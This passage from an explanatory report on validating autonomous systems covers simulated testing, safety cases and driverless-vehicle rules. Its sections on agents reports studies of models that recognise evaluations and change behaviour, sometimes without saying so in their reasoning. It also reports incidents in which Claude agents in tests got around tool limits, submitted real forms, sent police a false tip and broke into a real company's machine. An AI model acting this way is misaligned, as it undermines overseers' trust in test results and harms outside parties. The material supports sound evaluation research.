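*π*ₕ*π*ₐ + (1 − *π*ₕ)(1 − *π*ₐ)

where *π*ₕ is the probability that the effect exists given the human data, and *π*ₐ is the same probability given the models' answers. If these are 0.95 and 0.8, the score is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. For effects with a direction, there is a third term, so that strong evidence for opposite effects gets a low score. The second score compares the sizes of the effects. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the sizes are no closer than unrelated numbers would be.

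The models scored from 0.36 to 0.59 on direction and from about 0 to 0.29 on size. The scales differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the models clearly did badly on size. They weren't very good on direction either, since uninformative answers to a yes-or-no question would score 0.5.

Describing the participants in more detail did not reliably help. When Gemini 3 Flash received a full backstory for each participant, its first score rose from 0.50 to 0.67 on individual thinking but fell from 0.51 to 0.20 on games between people. The ten models include small ones, such as GPT-5 Nano, and stronger models might do better.

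A simulation can get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong, and that can be enough to change a verdict. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead of a car, which reaches the crossing 1.8 s later. If real pedestrians speed up to 2.2 m/s when they see a car coming, they cover 4 m in that time and clear a 3.5 m lane. If simulated pedestrians speed up only to 1.6 m/s, they cover 2.9 m and the car hits them.

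Simulated customers also need to be checked against real ones. A shop could give both groups the same goals and compare how often each lies about a receipt, gives up or gets a refund it shouldn't. The refund comparison matters most, because simulated customers may sound natural but be too honest or too patient to expose the agent's faults.

Williams and colleagues avoid simulated users by taking the user's messages from real conversations. No user responds to what the new model says, so the test is partly open-loop. In their early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, though that might not hold for an agent that has to negotiate.

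### Agents that recognise a test

A language-model agent may also notice that it is in a simulator. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. AISI also calls awareness of being tested a key issue in alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

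A result from simulation may not hold outside it if the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 0.5% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96% of simulated runs, the tester measures a failure rate of about 0.9%. If it is suspicious in only 5% of real tasks, the real rate is about 9.5%. Running more of the same tests would make the 0.9% estimate more precise but no closer to the real rate.

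The tester could look only at runs in which the agent shows no suspicion of being tested, but 1,000 runs would include about 40 of these, and 40 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 7%. This approach also assumes that the agent's written reasoning reveals its suspicions. According to a forum post, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, researchers who examined the internals of Anthropic's Mythos model found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning this in its reasoning. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than the model before it.

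How much does the suspicion change? Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in a safety test with the same models in similar real situations. The test was about whether a coding agent respects warnings. One would expect the models to behave better when they suspected a test, but all six did worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) ("OpenAI admitted that its AI models detect when they are being evaluated") gives the figures:

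| | In the test | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned a test | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% |
| Success in respecting warnings | 10.2 to 37.4 points lower than in real use | – |

The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain this result. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. They succeeded only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, in which case a warning looks like a trap.

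These figures alone could be a coincidence, since models that guess wrong may also be worse at the task. But Hsu and Arnesen also found in an experiment that telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, while telling it a correct purpose substantially raised its success rate and telling it an incorrect one substantially lowered it.

The first half of this result gives some reason to doubt that test awareness matters. So does OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, which reports that models with better scores on the test tended to do better in real use too, so the test was still useful for comparing models. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The forum post adds that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found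 early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 so aware of being tested that Apollo expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

The doubters seem to be right that a model's awareness of being tested can be harmless by itself. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model that suspects a test will often also guess at its purpose. The error can go in either direction, so a tester can't simply add a safety margin. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison is also limited, because the real situations only roughly matched the test and six models from one company are a small sample.

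### Making the test harder to recognise

The obvious remedy is to make tests look like real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of conventional test as tests, often because of clear signs such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of their simulated ones as tests. This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which is a stricter standard than whether it does so unprompted during the task. AISI has built a tool with a similar aim, which places agents in realistic imitations of working environments.

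OpenAI warns that a simulated setting that convinced one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation even when the task comes from real use. Training may add to the problem, since OpenAI found that during some training its models increasingly reasoned about how a task was graded or supervised, which it calls "metagaming".

A tester can also measure the effect instead of trying to remove it. If an agent fails equally often whatever the tester says about the test's purpose, its guesses about that purpose probably matter little. If the failure rate changes a lot, the result depends on something that will be different after release. The most direct check is to keep comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen have begun to do. This comparison comes too late for a model's first release, but it shows how far to trust the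 same test next time.

### When a test reaches the real world

Testers normally rely on isolation to keep an agent's mistakes harmless. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

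Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two incidents. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but it submitted the real form after the copy either failed to load or was accidentally closed by the model. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

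More serious incidents had come to light in the summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that models in hacking exercises reached the internet because of a configuration error in another company's test environment. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but couldn't. It then found a real company's machine and broke into it. The model considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated party in only 1% of the passages in its reasoning.

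Here the assumption that everything was part of a test contributed to real harm. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), another model in the same series of incidents stopped after identifying the cloud account it had entered as unrelated to the exercise. But it had already scanned about 9,000 targets, and at another point in its run it broke into one company's application, so a tester could not have relied on it to act cautiously.

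In August, AISI reported an incident in one of its own tests, where it had given agents internet access so that they had the tools a real attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it made before resuming most of its tests: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while the tests run, and a review of how it designs them. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

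Cutting the connection protects outsiders but makes the test less realistic, and an agent that can't open any web page has one more clue that it is being tested. As a compromise, Williams and colleagues suggest giving the agent only simulated tools and letting the program that simulates them look things up on real services but not change anything. A form the agent submits then never reaches a real service. Access still needs limits, because reading can do harm too. In two of Anthropic's cases, the model changed nothing and only retrieved data it should have paid for.

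## How are the methods combined, and what if they disagree?

Comparing simulated runs with track tests is one example of checking the same requirement in several ways and investigating when the results differ. Webster, Western and colleagues call this *corroborative verification and validation* in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016). They tried it on BERT2, the robot that hands objects to people, using probabilistic model checking, simulation and experiments with volunteers. Each of these methods is more realistic than the one before but covers fewer possibilities.

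### One requirement, three answers

The main requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed, the researchers' estimate of what a factory would need. For a research robot, they set the threshold at 60%. They considered only people who know how the robot works and want the handover to succeed.

In the first formal model, each of the robot's three sensors was right 95% of the time, and the model checker calculated a success rate of 99.9995%. In simulation, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, because the robot often dropped the object before the person could take it. The formal model had left out such drops, and the simulation's own check would have missed them because it began only once the sensors reported that the person was ready. The researchers noticed the problem by watching early runs and changed the check to start when the robot grasps the object.

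At least one of the two figures was wrong, but the team couldn't tell which from the disagreement alone. Before inviting volunteers, they had the real robot pick up and carry the object 100 times, and it dropped the object three times. The formal model had therefore overstated the reliability of the robot's grip, and the simulator had greatly understated it.

Ten volunteers then practised with the robot and did ten handovers each. Of these 100 handovers, 88 succeeded. The robot dropped the object twice, failed to register that the person was pulling seven times, and lost track of the object three times. The simulator's 80% success rate was fairly close to the real 88% only because two errors partly cancelled out, as it produced too many drops and none of these sensor failures.

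### Correcting the models and the checks

The researchers gave the simulator more realistic physical properties and made its tracking system lose the object in 3.1% of readings. They also let the simulated people pull more gently, lowering the minimum force from 5 newtons to 1. They chose this value by trial and error to get roughly the right failure rate. In the next 500 simulated handovers, 439 succeeded (87.8%).

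The formal model was harder to correct. Putting in the measured sensor failure rates made almost no difference, because the modelled robot kept reading its sensors for up to 100 seconds until all three agreed. A wrong reading only delayed the handover. But the measured rates were for whole handovers, however many readings the robot took in each. The researchers therefore allowed each sensor one result per handover, and then added the other kinds of failure:

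| Change to the formal model | Calculated success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9995% |
| Measured sensor failure rates | 99.9995% |
| One result per sensor in each handover | 90.0% |
| Dropped objects (2%) | 88.2% |
| Software crashes (0.2%) | 88.0% |

The crash in the last row occurred in one of the 500 simulation runs, when the robot's program stopped because it couldn't connect to its motion planner in time. The volunteers never saw it, but a crash that occurs once in 500 runs has an 82% chance of not appearing in 100 runs. It may have happened only because the simulation overloaded the computer, but the team kept it in the model to be cautious.

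Another disagreement came from the wording of the requirement that the robot shall hand over the object if the person is ready. The robot met it in all 446 simulated cases but in only 88 of 98 real ones. The simulation's check relied on the sensors to determine whether the person was ready, so if they missed a person's pull, the robot could hold on and still meet the requirement. In the experiments, observers judged whether the person was ready. Webster and colleagues concluded that the simulation's check needs changing.

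Some requirements couldn't be checked with every method. The formal model contained no speeds or distances, so it couldn't be used to check the rule that the robot must start at restricted speed. The robot broke this rule in 20 of 98 experiments and 63 of 500 simulated runs. Another rule limits the speed of the robot's hand within 10 cm of a person. The simulated robot never came that close, so only the experiments tested this rule.

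### How much is the agreement worth?

After the corrections, the three methods gave success rates of 88.0%, 87.8% and 88.0%, which Webster and colleagues summarise as 87.9% ± 0.1%. This margin describes only how closely the three figures match. The experiments leave much more uncertainty, since 88 successes in 100 give a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%. The other two figures share this uncertainty because the researchers used the same experiments to set the failure rates in both models.

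The formal model could hardly have disagreed by then. Its 88.2% is the product of three success rates from the experiments, for the pressure sensor, the tracking system and the grip:

91/98 × 95/98 × 98/100 ≈ 0.882

A harder test would be to set the failure rates using five of the volunteers and predict the results for the other five.

The conclusion that the robot misses the 95% target is still sound, but the evidence for it comes from the experiments. A robot that met the target exactly would fail 12 or more times in 100 only about 0.4% of the time. The other methods helped the team mainly by exposing mistakes, including the crash, the missing drops and the misleading definition of "ready".

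If a team runs out of time or computing power before the figures agree, Webster and colleagues suggest claiming only what all the methods support. For example, if the methods give 92%, 98% and 93%, the team can claim a reliability of at least 92%. This is cautious unless even the lowest figure is too high, which could happen if all three methods leave out the same kind of failure.

### Errors that methods share

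Suppose two methods each miss 10% of serious faults. If they miss faults independently, only 1% of serious faults will be missed by both. But if half of each method's misses come from a mistake in a shared specification, at least 5% will be missed by both. Adding more methods that use the same specification won't reduce this below 5%.

At the crossing, a model checker, a search and a monitor that all use □ (*d* > 0) will accept a car that drives past someone waiting to cross. Similarly, if the methods share a simulator whose roads are always dry, a coverage campaign, a search and a regression suite can all give good results for a car that can't stop in the rain. The same engineer may also write the proof, the scenarios and the monitor's tests, and may leave out a pedestrian stepping from behind a van in all three because she never thought of that case.

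Webster and colleagues warn against running both model checking and tests on one formal model, because both would share its mistakes. They cite Kirwan and others, who for this reason built a simulator and a formal model of a navigating robot separately. The speed and distance checks in Webster and colleagues' own experiments had a related weakness. They relied on the robot's sensors, so a sensor error could have hidden a violation. The team recommends independent sensors for real projects.

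One language model can write the scenarios, simulate the customers and grade the runs. If it gets the shop's refund rules wrong, all three parts of the test may contain the same mistake.

### A safety case for the crossing

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It divides this main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For the crossing, the main claim might be that on dry roads, at up to 50 km/h, the car hits fewer than one in 100,000 of the pedestrians who step out 25 to 30 m ahead.

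| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The specification covers what matters at the crossing | Driving instructors review it and watch recorded runs |
| 2. A car that reacts within 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² stops within 23.1 m | A proof |
| 3. The simulated car fails in fewer than one in 100,000 cases | 300,000 simulated runs without a failure |
| 4. The simulated tests included the difficult cases | Coverage of light, clothing and walking speed, and a search that found no failure |
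| 5. The real car reacts and brakes like the simulated one | Matched runs on a test track |
| 6. An update has not made the car worse | A regression suite and some repeated track tests |
| 7. The car notices when the conditions no longer hold | A monitor that slows it down on wet roads or when braking is weak |

Suppose the simulator draws pedestrians too clearly. The simulated car reacts in 0.5 s, but the real one needs 0.9 s to recognise a person. Step 5 is then false. The proof in step 2 is still correct, but the real car doesn't meet its conditions. Step 3 is still true, but only of the simulated car. The real car needs 28.6 m to stop, so if a pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead, the car hits them at about 24 km/h. More coverage or a longer search wouldn't reveal this, because both use the same simulator.

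The track tests would reveal it, because the real car would stop more than 5 m later than the simulated one. But if the car is slow to recognise only one pedestrian in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that 100 track tests will all look normal. The real failure rate could then be about 100 times the rate in the main claim. Step 5 is therefore the weak point of this safety case, and the developer needs either better evidence for it or a more modest claim.

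### What regulators and standards require

Regulators have begun to ask for this kind of argument. In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two sets because countries belong to different treaties.

The first, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Despite the vote, it was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) gave official notice of the draft on 30 July. It will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months of the notice.

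The second is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a treaty that includes the United States. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country has to bring these rules into its own law. A country may decide that it can't. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and may add a chapter on safety cases, according to documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). NHTSA is taking comments until July 2027.

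GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises what the global regulation requires of manufacturers:

- a system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life
- tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads
- a documented safety case
- monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use

According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said that both sets of rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

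The January draft required manufacturers to show that all three kinds of test are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. An amendment proposed in June, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also require them to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. For the crossing, a manufacturer might have to state that its simulator models dry roads well but has never matched results from a wet one. Authorities could ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests under the draft, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). An earlier UN regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, already has an annex on the credibility of simulation tools.

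For in-service monitoring, regulators want warning signs that appear before anyone is hurt. GlobalAutoRegs lists European Commission research that tested possible indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best reported indicator, which used the distance to the vehicle ahead, would rank a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. It is useful for spotting trends across a fleet, but crashes are so rare that most individual alarms would still come from normal driving.

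Some details remain unsettled. In September the UK reported that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment instructions, and that some instructions have no matching requirement. The Commission has listed how to test whether a safety case is suitable as a topic for the next phase of work.

UL 4600 is a safety standard for products that operate without human supervision, built around the safety case. Its third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard prescribes the topics that a safety case must address, according to UL, but meeting it does not guarantee safety. The scope clause in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and says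 that design teams are expected to add their own topics.

### Arguing towards the wanted conclusion

A developer usually writes its own safety case and wants it to succeed, so it may look hard for flaws in a track test that contradicts the simulator but accept without question one that agrees. This can happen even without a commercial motive. Webster and colleagues kept correcting their models until the figures matched, so they were less likely to find errors that didn't make the figures disagree.

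The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported the global regulation but had different complaints about parts of the January draft. It argued that rules about a company's internal processes depend on the judgement of the people involved, even with outside review. It also objected that the draft regulated even the qualifications of simulation staff but never defined how much validation is "sufficient". The Alliance has an interest in lighter rules, but it is right that a manufacturer needs to know when it has done enough validation.

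Defenders of safety cases can reply that fixed tests also depend on judgement, because somebody has to choose them, and that a developer can tune a car to pass a known list. A safety case records the judgements in writing, so an assessor who doubts step 5 can ask for more track tests. Webster and colleagues also cite advice from Hawkins and others to separate the argument that a system is safe from the argument that the evidence deserves confidence. For the crossing, the developer would have to explain in the second argument why 100 track tests are enough, which would be hard.

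The reply is convincing only if the assessor can see all the evidence, including unfavourable results, and has no stake in approval. Developers can also guard against fooling themselves by deciding beforehand what evidence would defeat each step. For step 5, that might be any track test in which the real car stops more than half a metre beyond the point where the simulated one does. A separate team could then try to find such a test.
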